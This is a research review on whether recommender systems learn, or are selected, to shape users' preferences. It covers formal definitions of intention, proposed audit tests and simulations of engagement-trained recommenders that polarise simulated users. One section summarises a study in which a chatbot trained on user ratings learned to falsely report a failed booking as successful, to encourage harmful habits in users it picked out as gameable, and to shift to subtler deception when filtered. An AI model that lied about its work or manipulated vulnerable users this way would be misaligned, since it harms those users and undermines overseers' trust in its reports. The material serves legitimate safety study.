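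The path makes an incentive possible, but whether there is one depends on the numbers. Suppose a recommender serves a viewer on Monday and Tuesday, and counts clicks on both days. On Monday it can show her chess or music. Music earns 0.30 clicks on Monday and 0.25 on Tuesday. Chess leaves her fixed on chess, which raises Tuesday's clicks to 0.40. The table gives the two-day totals for two versions of the example, in which chess earns either 0.20 or 0.35 on Monday. (All the figures are invented.)

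| | Chess earns 0.20 on Monday | Chess earns 0.35 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Show chess | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Show music | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Show chess, but her interests stay as music would leave them | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Show music, but her interests end up as chess would leave them | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Chess is the best choice in both versions. In both, the system also has an incentive to control her interests, because chess would earn less if it did not change her interests.

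Intention requires a different comparison. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action made no difference to it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this for machine learning. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

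We can treat the viewer's interests the same way, by supposing that she will become fixed on chess whatever the system shows. If chess earns 0.20 on Monday, the system would do better with music (0.70 against 0.60), so it was showing chess to change her. If chess earns 0.35, the system would still show chess (0.75 against 0.70). It benefits from changing her but would have made the same choice without that benefit.

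The full definitions count more outcomes as intended than this simple test does, because people can act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella because he gains from both deaths. He would plant it for either death alone, so if we ask about one death at a time, he seems to have intended neither. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action at least as good. When chess earns 0.35 on Monday, that set contains both Monday's clicks and the viewer's fixation, so under the full definition the system intends both.

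For Russell's claim, the simple test is more useful. It is close to reallyeli's question of whether training would select the same model without the gain from predictability. If it would, removing the gain would not protect anyone. We can therefore call shaping deliberate simplification if it happens because it makes people easier to predict or serve, and would stop without that gain.

Deliberate shaping need not be harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it did not try to change the students' beliefs. Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, they argue that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that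 a recommender would have to learn which changes people want.

### A thermostat and a tie

Observers often cannot see a system's goals, so Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes course. They apply this test to software that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin at the far end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the software, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. Software trained with coins in many places did change its route, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin.

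The result is less clear for a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees. If we guarantee a warm room, the heating stays off, so the thermostat seems to intend warmth. But it is still following the same rule, and whether its behaviour has changed depends on whether "behaviour" means the rule or the action. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition can cover a very broad range of systems, but think it is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as maximising something.

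*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a stricter criterion, which is whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If we rewired the heater to blow cold air, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room. An engineer would notice and change the rule, so the aim of warming the room is the engineer's.

A trained recommender whose settings no longer change is in much the same position. If people stopped responding to its nudges, it would keep nudging until somebody retrained it. It adapts only during training, so we should look for a reason there. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, base a definition on this idea. They compare the policy a system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two policies would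 make different recommendations in at least one situation, the system exploits what they call user tampering.

This criterion covers some behaviour that few people would object to. A music service that spaces out a listener's favourite songs so that she doesn't tire of them would behave differently if it couldn't influence her later preferences. It therefore meets the criterion, even though it keeps her tastes from narrowing.

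The way a recommender breaks ties can also narrow a viewer's interests. Suppose a greedy recommender, which counts only the next click, has two videos that each have a 30% chance of a click, and only one of them would narrow the viewer's interests. The software picks the one with the lower catalogue number, which happens to be the one that narrows. The viewer's later interests do not affect its reward, so it has no incentive to control them and does not intend the narrowing.

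Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives the same answer for a different reason. The other video is already just as good before we guarantee any outcome, so no outcome is needed to explain the choice. But this also means that, compared with the other video, the recommender does not intend to get a click. To conclude sensibly that it does, we have to compare its choice with showing a duller video or nothing at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the analyst choose the alternatives, and the result can depend on that choice.

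If the software broke ties at random, an observer could mistake chance for intent. She might guarantee the narrowing, run the system again, see it choose the other video by chance and infer that it had intended to narrow the viewer's interests. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition matches the one based on goals only for a system that always chooses the best available option and changes its policy only for a strictly higher reward. Real recommenders probably face many near-ties, so an experimenter would need to repeat the comparison many times.

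The tie-breaking rule may also have been selected for its results. Suppose the team tested it for a month against a rule that put newer videos first, and kept it because it brought more clicks. If those extra clicks came from viewers whose interests had narrowed, then selection explains the narrowing, even though the recommender optimizes only for the next click.

### Shah's doubt and Vendrov's reply

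Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that recommenders do anything deliberately. Writing on the Alignment Forum, he contrasted them with the kind of system behind the central problem in his field, one that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its makers had not seen before.

Ivan Vendrov, who had written a post in favour of work on recommenders, called this "the real crux". He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders were trained with reinforcement learning, and that these can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. They also constantly meet new situations because the world keeps changing. But he agreed that the evidence for specific problems was quite weak and speculative.

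Vendrov's reply answers the claim that no recommender can plan, but it doesn't show that any recommender plans to make people predictable. A system could, for example, plan a varied month of viewing to keep someone from getting bored. Shah asks for more than deliberate simplification requires, since a policy that came out of hundreds of product tests may involve no planning and still be in use only because it made people steadier. His doubt therefore applies mainly to the idea that a system learned a strategy of making people predictable. It leaves open the possibility that product tests selected a policy for that effect.

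### Showing that people changed

All of this presupposes that people have changed. Better forecasts alone cannot show that, but an experiment can separate learning from change.

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to use either a personalised feed (the treated group) or a feed that shows the newest items first (the untreated group) for a year. Before and after the year, they show everyone random slates, which are sets of items chosen without regard to the person. They then fit the best forecasting model they can, using the same amount and kind of data for each group, and record its log loss in bits per item. The figures below are invented.

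| Group | Items shown | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | Random slates | 0.60 |
| Untreated, a year later | Random slates | 0.58 |
| Treated, a year later | Random slates | 0.55 |
| Treated, a year later | Their own feed | 0.48 |

Log loss falls by 0.12 between the first row and the last. A fall of 0.02 also appears in people who never had the personalised feed, so that part is background change. On random slates, log loss falls by 0.03 more in the treated group than in those people, and this is the feed's effect on people. The remaining 0.07 arises because the feed selects items that people respond to predictably, and this gain disappears when they see a random slate. Attributing the whole fall to changes in people would overstate the feed's effect on them fourfold.

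Even the 0.03 difference in log loss needs checking, because people who click less are easier to forecast. For a model that used only the average click rate, a drop in that rate from 13.9% to 12.7% would lower log loss from 0.58 to 0.55. Researchers should therefore report click rates as well, or ask people to choose one item from each slate so that everybody makes the same number of choices. They also have to follow up people who have stopped using the service. With a model this simple, each group would need at least about 7,200 displayed items for a difference of 0.03 to reach two standard errors.

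The result also depends on what the untreated group has in place of the recommender. Carroll and colleagues suggest random recommendations, newest-first order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all as possible comparisons. If the untreated group spent the year on a rival platform that also narrowed people's interests, the experiment would understate the effect.

### Tests of the cause

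Once researchers have found a change in people, they can look for its cause. The table sets out what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Design | Learned strategy | Selection | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the system as if people had not changed | Narrowing continues if a rule imposes it | Narrowing shrinks | Narrowing shrinks only if product tests also use the new score | Narrowing continues |
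| Change how far ahead training looks | Little change | Narrowing grows once later gains can repay the cost | The length of product tests matters more | No point at which the cost is repaid |
| Look for early clicks given up | Possible, if a rule requires it | Yes, if the item that changes people is not the best one to show | Possible in winning versions | Only through error or exploration |
| Compare people who are easy and hard to predict | Depends on the rule | More shaping where the gain is larger | Winning versions gain most where people become steadier | No extra shaping of people with similar tastes |
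| Withdraw the system | Change may last or fade | Change lasts at least until the next visit | Change lasts at least until the test measures it | Change may last or fade |
| Inspect learned values | Nothing distinctive | Higher value for actions that make people steadier | Nothing distinctive | No such value |
| Read design records | Steadier users are a goal | The reward counts later clicks, but nobody asks for steadier users | Launches depend on long tests | No link between steadier users and decisions |

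Scoring the system as if people had not changed comes closest to the definition of deliberate simplification. This is the purpose of path-specific objectives, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tried on the simulated news site. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to push into a bad state on purpose. They suggest political beliefs as an example. Their method gives each action the following score:

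score = expected reward if the system takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have after a default action.

In the diagram, this cuts the arrows from the decision to the delicate part. If showing music is the default in the chess example, music scores 0.55. When chess earns 0.20 on Monday, it scores 0.45, so the system switches to music and the viewer's interests stay as they were. When chess earns 0.35, it scores 0.60, so the system still shows chess and she still becomes fixed on it.

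Researchers could train one recommender normally and another with the cut, then compare how predictable their users are on random slates. If log loss was 0.55 for users of the normal recommender and 0.57 for users of the other, 0.02 of the 0.03 effect would depend on the incentive and the remaining 0.01 would be a side effect. For an outer loop, the equivalent cut is to compare versions on people who have used neither, much as a user-day experiment does.

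Cutting an incentive can fail without anyone noticing. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) warns that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it. Engineers might cut the path through a viewer's political opinions but leave the path through her anger, and the feed would be much the same. The paper notes that a more emotional user may be easier to predict.

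Retraining can bring the influence back as well. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks a model predicts from the viewer's original opinions, so that changing her opinions doesn't increase the reward. But engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, as *Discovering Agents* points out, and those clicks partly reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. Under one plausible reading, the recommender still adapts to how it influences people, even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

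A cut may also reduce narrowing for an unrelated reason, for instance because it makes the recommender less accurate. Narrowing that continues after a successful cut is also informative. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, consider the possibility that the content a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise her. A system with no incentive to change her would still show her that content.

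Interventions can change more than the experimenter meant them to. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. If we applied the behavioural definition mechanically, we would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. It more likely refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which revealed what the instructions were for. Researchers who tell a recommender that a user's tastes are fixed may likewise be giving it other information about her.

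### Horizon, sacrifice and targets

Changing the horizon is easier, since engineers can train the same system with several discount factors. A learned strategy should appear only when later rewards count enough to outweigh the immediate reward the system gives up, which in the earlier investment example happened at a discount factor of about 0.91. However, a longer horizon also rewards the system for keeping people interested, which may require a more varied feed. If this incentive is stronger, it could hide a real incentive to narrow people's tastes. Long-horizon training is also often noisier, so the system may fail to find a strategy that would have increased its total reward. A short horizon doesn't rule out deliberate shaping either, as shown by the learners that cooperated with their future selves at a discount factor of zero.

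Giving up clicks early on is more specific evidence of deliberate shaping. A greedy system shows the item that a person is most likely to click, so a consistent pattern of passing over that item needs explaining. Kasirzadeh and Evans report such a pattern with simulated users. Exploration also gives up clicks, but it loses its value once the system can forecast a person's response to an item, so it should stop then even if she has not changed. A shaping strategy should continue until she has. Rules that promote new video makers or require variety also reduce clicks, and an auditor would have to switch them off or allow for them.

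A sacrifice is evidence that the shaping is deliberate, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it isn't. In the chess example, the recommender gives up clicks on Monday only if chess gets fewer clicks than music that day, so it could be shaping the user deliberately without giving up any.

It would be stronger evidence if the system focused on people who are hard to predict, because their predictability has the most room to improve. The test should compare people with similar tastes and click rates, some of whom the system predicts well and some badly. A system that deliberately simplified its users would show more of the narrowing items to the badly predicted group, then fewer once those people became predictable.

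Chance alone can produce the same result. Suppose everyone's true log loss is 0.60, and monthly measurements vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10. The tenth of users with the highest measurements will average about 0.78 in that month and 0.60 in the next, even though nobody has changed. A control group chosen at random from that tenth would show the same fall. Exploration also tends to concentrate on people the system has little data on. And if the hardest people to predict are also the hardest to change, a system that deliberately makes its users easier to predict might leave them alone and target people who are easier to change.

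Withdrawing the system is a better test of the harm than of its cause. If treated people are still easier to forecast after months of random slates, the change has outlasted the feed, but a side effect can last as long as a deliberate one. A quick recovery doesn't rule out a strategy either, because the running feed could have maintained the change, without giving anything up, by showing people what they had come to like. Recovery would rule out a strategy only if the change faded before a person's next visit, too soon for the system to gain from it.

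### Looking inside the system and the company

Some reinforcement learners estimate the future reward from each action, and engineers can read these estimates. They could compare items that are equally likely to get an immediate click and check whether the system assigns a higher value to the ones that make users more predictable. That would be stronger evidence of deliberate shaping than a high value for users who are already predictable. Those users may simply be more interested or more loyal, and a system can learn that they bring more reward without learning how to make other users predictable.

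Many systems store no such estimates in a form that anyone can read. Carroll and colleagues note that a model's picture of the world is often implicit and may not divide a person into beliefs and preferences as we do, so a plan to change someone might not be recognisable as one. More encouragingly, researchers found patterns of activity in game-playing software, trained on capture-the-flag, that corresponded to facts such as the status of the flag. We shouldn't expect to find a comparable plan in a system whose behaviour results from selection, because the record of which versions were eliminated explains that behaviour.

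The company owns that record, along with its targets, launch reports and internal messages. These are the best evidence of deliberate design, and they also show which results the company counted in training and product tests. But they can mislead. A sales team may boast of an influence over users that the product does not have, while engineers who pursue "retention" may never write down that steadier users are easier to retain. A memo that warns of narrowing shows that somebody foresaw it, but not that anybody wanted it. Carroll and colleagues, citing a legal scholar's work on consumer protection, report that most American laws on deceptive trading do not require proof of intent, but courts still treat such proof as key evidence.

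Most of these tests need the company's help. Outsiders can recruit people, show them random slates and see how long a change lasts. To detect whether the system sacrificed clicks early on, they would also need its click forecasts for the items it passed over. Carroll and colleagues say that platforms keep their recommenders secret partly to stop people gaming them, and that a proven case of manipulation would probably damage the company that allowed the research. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation code in 2023, it withheld the trained models' weights, which an auditor would have needed most.

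## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

Researchers can freely run most of the tests in the previous section on simulated people, because they can read a simulated person's true preferences, restart her from the same point and change how far ahead the recommender is trained to optimize. Krueger's simulated news site relied on population-based training to make changing its users a strategy worth learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning, which they say Facebook had begun to use, would also produce this strategy.

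### A recommender of political posts

Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to illustrate the difference between clicks and opinions. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Despite their identical records, Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The causal diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's opinions, between earlier recommendations and later clicks.

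In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It keeps count of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. Training uses five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
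|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Users' opinions change by a single rule. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists do not change. The rule simplifies Christopher Bail and colleagues' finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

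The trained recommender treats a left-wing user in three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the posts, it mostly shows left-wing and centrist items, and her responses reveal which kind of user she is. In the second quarter, it mainly shows right-wing posts, which she rarely clicks. In the second half, it mainly shows left-wing posts, which she now clicks more often than she would have at the start. Right-wing users get the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrist users, whom the recommender cannot change, mostly get what they liked from the beginning.

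The second phase would be hard to explain as a side effect, because the recommender passes over posts with a 40% chance of a click for posts with a 10% chance. The centrist serves as a control, since the recommender stops giving up likelier clicks when it has nothing to gain by doing so. The same phases appeared with users who were not in the training set, including one with a 50% chance of clicking left-wing posts.

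Even a weak polarising effect is worth exploiting in this simulation, because the effect never fades. Suppose the recommender has already identified the user as the strong left one. Showing her only left-wing posts earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing one right-wing post first loses 0.3 clicks, but it increases the total if it raises her chance of clicking each of the other 29 posts by more than 0.3/29, or about one percentage point. If each right-wing post raised her chance by a tenth (an invented figure), seven of them would take it to the ceiling, and the total would be about 18 clicks.

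The gain over a simpler method is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always shows the source that has done best. They report that the two earned similar rewards over 10,000 test runs for each user. They find this worrying because the recommender settled on the polarising policy every time they retrained it, even though a cruder policy did about as well. But about three of the baseline's ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the baseline also polarises users by accident and benefits from doing so. Comparing the recommender with one that never shows opposing posts would better measure how much the polarising strategy increases the reward.

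This recommender makes its users more susceptible, but not always more predictable. When the moderate left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post rises from 30% to 50%, her clicks become harder to forecast. They become easier to forecast than they were at the start only if the chance rises above 70%. The simulation therefore supports Russell's later wording, about susceptibility, better than the wording in his book.

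In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) followed up this work by deliberately rewarding recommenders for manipulating users. The study therefore models manipulation that the designer intended, rather than a strategy that nobody intended. Sparr says he did not set out to prove that such manipulation happens now, or even that current methods make it possible.

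### People whose choices become less random

Carroll, Russell and colleagues built the most direct model of an incentive to make people predictable. They represent each person's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. A person's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

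People do not always choose the item that suits them best. Ignoring how common each item is in the feed, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

e^(β × engagement),

where a higher β means less random choices. Suppose someone chooses between an item with engagement 1 and an item with engagement 0. If β is 1, she picks the better match 73% of the time, and her choice has an entropy of 0.84 bits. If β is 4, she picks it 98% of the time, and the entropy is 0.13 bits. Her average engagement rises from 0.73 to 0.98, although she likes each item as much as before.

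Carroll and colleagues made β depend on a person's position on the circle, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Users begin near 130 degrees, much closer to the lower peak. A recommender gains by moving them to 270 degrees, where the higher β makes their choices less random, so the simulation is built to reward making users more predictable. They say they did this to demonstrate the incentive, and that real settings may not have it.

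The rule for how preferences change comes from economics. Simulated users expect future feeds to resemble the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that would make those feeds more enjoyable. A recommender can therefore shift users towards a new taste by filling their feeds with items that match it. Users must choose an item every time and cannot leave, so the simulation excludes two of the drawbacks of settled users discussed earlier, that they click less and leave sooner.

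The researchers then trained two recommenders with the same method but different discount factors, 0 for a myopic system and 0.99 for a long-horizon one. The long-horizon system reached total engagement of 7.49, against 5.71 for the myopic one, a gain of 31%. It also shifted people's preferences further and concentrated them in one region. The myopic system shifted them in the same direction, but less. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted towards the nearer peak, at 80 degrees.

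This test varies the training horizon, and the result fits a learned strategy. The myopic system also moved people, so some of the shift needs no planning. But the comparison does not fully isolate predictability, because a long-horizon system might also gain by bringing people's tastes closer to the items in its feeds. Rerunning the simulation with β equal everywhere would show how much of the extra movement depends on the difference in randomness.

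### Penalising departures from safe shifts

The earlier proposal was to reward a recommender for clicks predicted from a person's original opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. If a user develops an interest in politics by herself, a system that relied on her old preferences would keep showing her too little political content.

Carroll and colleagues try to allow for this with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that they are willing to trust. In one, preferences stay where they began. In the other, which they call natural preference shifts, preferences develop as they would under random recommendations. Ideally, they would know how someone's tastes would develop if she could see and consider all the available content, and a random feed is their rough substitute.

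The penalty works by scoring each item a person chooses three times:

training score = engagement with her actual preferences + engagement with her initial preferences + engagement with the preferences she would have had under a random feed.

If the recommender changes someone so that she enjoys items she would otherwise have disliked, the first term rises but the other two fall. The table gives each system's total, which differs from the sum of its parts by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding.

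| System | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement from items that people would, on average, have been indifferent to at the start. Adding the penalty cut engagement by 30%, to 5.28, but raised the total score from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised system was trained to maximise that total, so the high score mainly shows that the training worked. Better evidence for the penalty is that preferences stayed visibly closer to where they began and to where a random feed would have taken them.

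With the penalty, the long-horizon system chose items that suited people's initial preferences (6.21) better than their actual ones (5.28), so people whose tastes had changed got a somewhat outdated feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that the method will penalise some harmless changes. A random feed is not always neutral either, since it erased the differences between people in Lankireddy and colleagues' model.

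A real platform would also have to estimate preferences it cannot observe. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to predict how people would respond to a new recommender. The network's estimates correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but they made the unpenalised system look safer than it was. Its estimated engagement under random-feed preferences was 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on that estimate would have thought the feed suited people's natural tastes moderately well, when it ran against them. The researchers also gave the network the rule that connects preferences to choices, which no real platform has.

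### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Developers can train chatbots on users' reactions much as platforms train recommenders on clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the possible effects in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on both.

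Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users gave lower ratings when it reported the failure. In another setting, users describe a habit such as gambling and want encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it.

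The researchers then made only some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Each user had a short profile, and the gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the gameable users' profiles did not describe them as gullible.

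Such targeting would be easy to miss in an average. If a chatbot gave harmful advice to every gameable user and nobody else, only 2% of conversations would contain harmful advice. The chatbot in the experiment scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

One remedy, adding safety examples to the training data, had little effect even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Another, using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the data, often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and turned to a subtler deception, trying to talk users out of making one.

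These experiments mostly show a system exploiting people as they are. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the gameable users were gameable from the start. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people. In the setting closest to Russell's argument, users are undecided about something risky, such as trying online bingo. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to take the risk. But the researchers had built in the reward for this, and they call the set-up unrealistic.

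Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with training on one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to unstable training and expect the result to change with better methods.

Work with real feedback shows a milder version of the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that learned from the "Love" reactions people gave to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The paper reports that the resulting model of users' reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to being refused. The developers combined this model with separate models that scored helpfulness and safety. Real feedback can therefore reward the wrong reply, as Williams and colleagues assumed, but this result does not show that a chatbot learned to pick out vulnerable people.

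### Language models as test users

Researchers have also begun to test recommenders on users played by language models, which can read a product description and give a reason for choosing it. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,000 such users choosing Amazon office products and 20,000 choosing toys and games. A language model wrote each user's profile from a real customer's purchase history. In each of 15 cycles, every user chose one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices. From time to time, the language model revised each profile to reflect the user's recent choices.

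The study compared two conventional recommenders, which score items directly, with two generative ones, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and generate it one code at a time. The generative systems generally kept each person's recommendations more varied and made different people's recommendations converge more slowly, but the codes they produced could still concentrate in a smaller part of the available range. Larger models kept more variety, and codes based on which items people bought together narrowed more than codes based on what the items were.

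These results are about the feedback loop, since Yang and colleagues measured what the recommenders showed and did not test whether any of them gave up clicks to change people. The simulated users also keep their original profile as an anchor, which limits how far their tastes can move. This design could understate lasting change in preferences, while a simulation in which tastes follow the feed could overstate it.

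Users simulated with language models do not yet closely match real people, even on present tastes. *SimUSER* (2025) tested two earlier simulators on film data, using a version of the task where guessing would be right about half the time. They were right 58% and 69% of the time. *AlignUSER* (2026) reports closer agreement with people after training simulated users on human behaviour and on the consequences of alternative choices. But a simulator could reproduce someone's choices today and still be wrong about how a year of recommendations would change them. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes earlier attempts to simulate narrowing feeds with language-model users as "still limited in depth".

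The accuracy of these simulators matters more as developers start using them not only to test recommenders but also to train them. According to the survey *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), some systems already have language models simulate users to generate training data for reinforcement learning. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on language models that compete for audiences, describes optimising models with simulated users as promising. A recommender may learn manipulation that fails in practice if simulated users are easier to influence than people, and an unsafe recommender may pass its tests if they are harder to influence.

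### From simulated users to real ones

The experiments by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues show that standard algorithms trained only for engagement can learn to change their simulated users when doing so is possible and increases engagement. Nobody told these recommenders to polarise people or to move them around a circle. The experiments don't show whether real people respond in the way the researchers assumed.

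Whether people move towards or away from the views they see matters as much as how far they move. In the political simulation, opposing posts push people further towards their own side. If people instead moved towards whatever they saw, right-wing posts would make a left-wing user less keen on left-wing ones. The second phase would then lose clicks both while she was seeing right-wing posts and afterwards. The best policy would be to show her left-wing posts from the start, as a myopic system would. Sparr's thesis draws on a model of opinion in which people can move either way.

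Noise is the other obstacle. Carroll and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 runs, with standard errors below 0.1, so a difference of 1.78 in engagement is easy to detect. If the real gain were a hundredth as large and individual results varied as much, telling the two systems apart at two standard errors could take about 250,000 runs of each. Real people also hear news, talk to friends and use other apps, whereas these simulated users change only in response to the feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans recommend that future simulations include, among other things, outside influences and longer periods of use.

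Experiments on people can replace some of the assumptions with measurements. Williams and colleagues did not run any, because repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage harmful habits would be costly and could be unethical. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a more controlled setting, in which participants in the United States, Britain and India discuss public policy, finance or health with a language model. It measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change, which would reveal tactics that work on simulated users but not on real people.

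## What deployed recommenders are built to do

The simulated recommenders that learned to change their users were rewarded for engagement, and their training credited an item with clicks that came many steps later. Most large feeds use a similar reward. Fewer credit an item with much later results, and those that do mostly count results over hours or days, which limits the changes in people that their training could reinforce.

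### From predictions to a feed

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a large video platform such as YouTube builds a feed. One system picks a short list of videos from the whole catalogue. A second predicts how the user would respond to each one, including whether they would click and how long they would watch. A third combines these predictions into a single score and sorts the videos by it. A last step adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety.

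According to Wu and colleagues, Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, combine the predictions with a formula that engineers tune, such as a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

Each s is a predicted response and each w is its weight. In an invented example, a watch has a weight of 1 and a like has a weight of 5. A video with a 40% chance of a watch and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.50, and one with a 30% chance of a watch and a 6% chance of a like scores 0.60. If engineers cut the weight on likes to 2, the scores become 0.44 and 0.42, and the first video ranks higher.

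X has published code for a feed of this kind. A neural network predicts how likely a reader is to respond to each post in various ways, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that likes raise a post's score and blocks lower it. The company says it has removed every hand-designed feature, so the network relies on the reader's past activity. A later description from X also lists advertisements among the sources of candidate posts. The score includes only predicted responses to the post being scored, so effects on the reader's later behaviour could enter only through the choice of weights or model.

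Some companies set weights according to users' later behaviour. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a short-video service whose engineers set the weights by studying how each kind of feedback related to the time people later spent in the app. If people who share videos go on to use the app more, sharing gets a larger weight. But keen users may both share more and stay longer, so the weight may reflect how keen they already were rather than any effect of sharing.

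Companies then use product tests to choose which version to keep. In *PROMISE* (2026), Kuaishou gave a new version of its feed to about 20 million users for seven days and compared them with as many users on the old version. Time in the app rose by 0.12% per user (95% confidence interval 0.06% to 0.18%). *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kwai Brazil, a related app, in which usage time rose by 0.37% and the number of users who came back after a week rose by 0.19%. *PIT* (2026) reports a 24-day test whose main measures were time in the app and LT7, a seven-day measure of continued use.

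Tests of this size can detect very small changes in behaviour, but a week is too short to show the benefit of a strategy like the earlier one, which took 17 daily sessions with one user to produce a net benefit.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommenders and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance. A platform can probably comply by listing signals such as likes and viewing time, without revealing how far into the future its recommender is trained to optimize.

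### Facebook's notifications

Facebook was using long-horizon training by 2018 to decide which notifications to send. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe the software behind it. The previous system predicted whether a person would click a notification and whether a meaningful interaction would follow, then filtered notifications by a weighted score. For some notifications, the engineers replaced it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the total future reward, Q, from each possible action. The actions here are sending a notification and dropping it, and the software sends when

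Q(send) − Q(drop)

is large enough. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, less a penalty for each notification sent.

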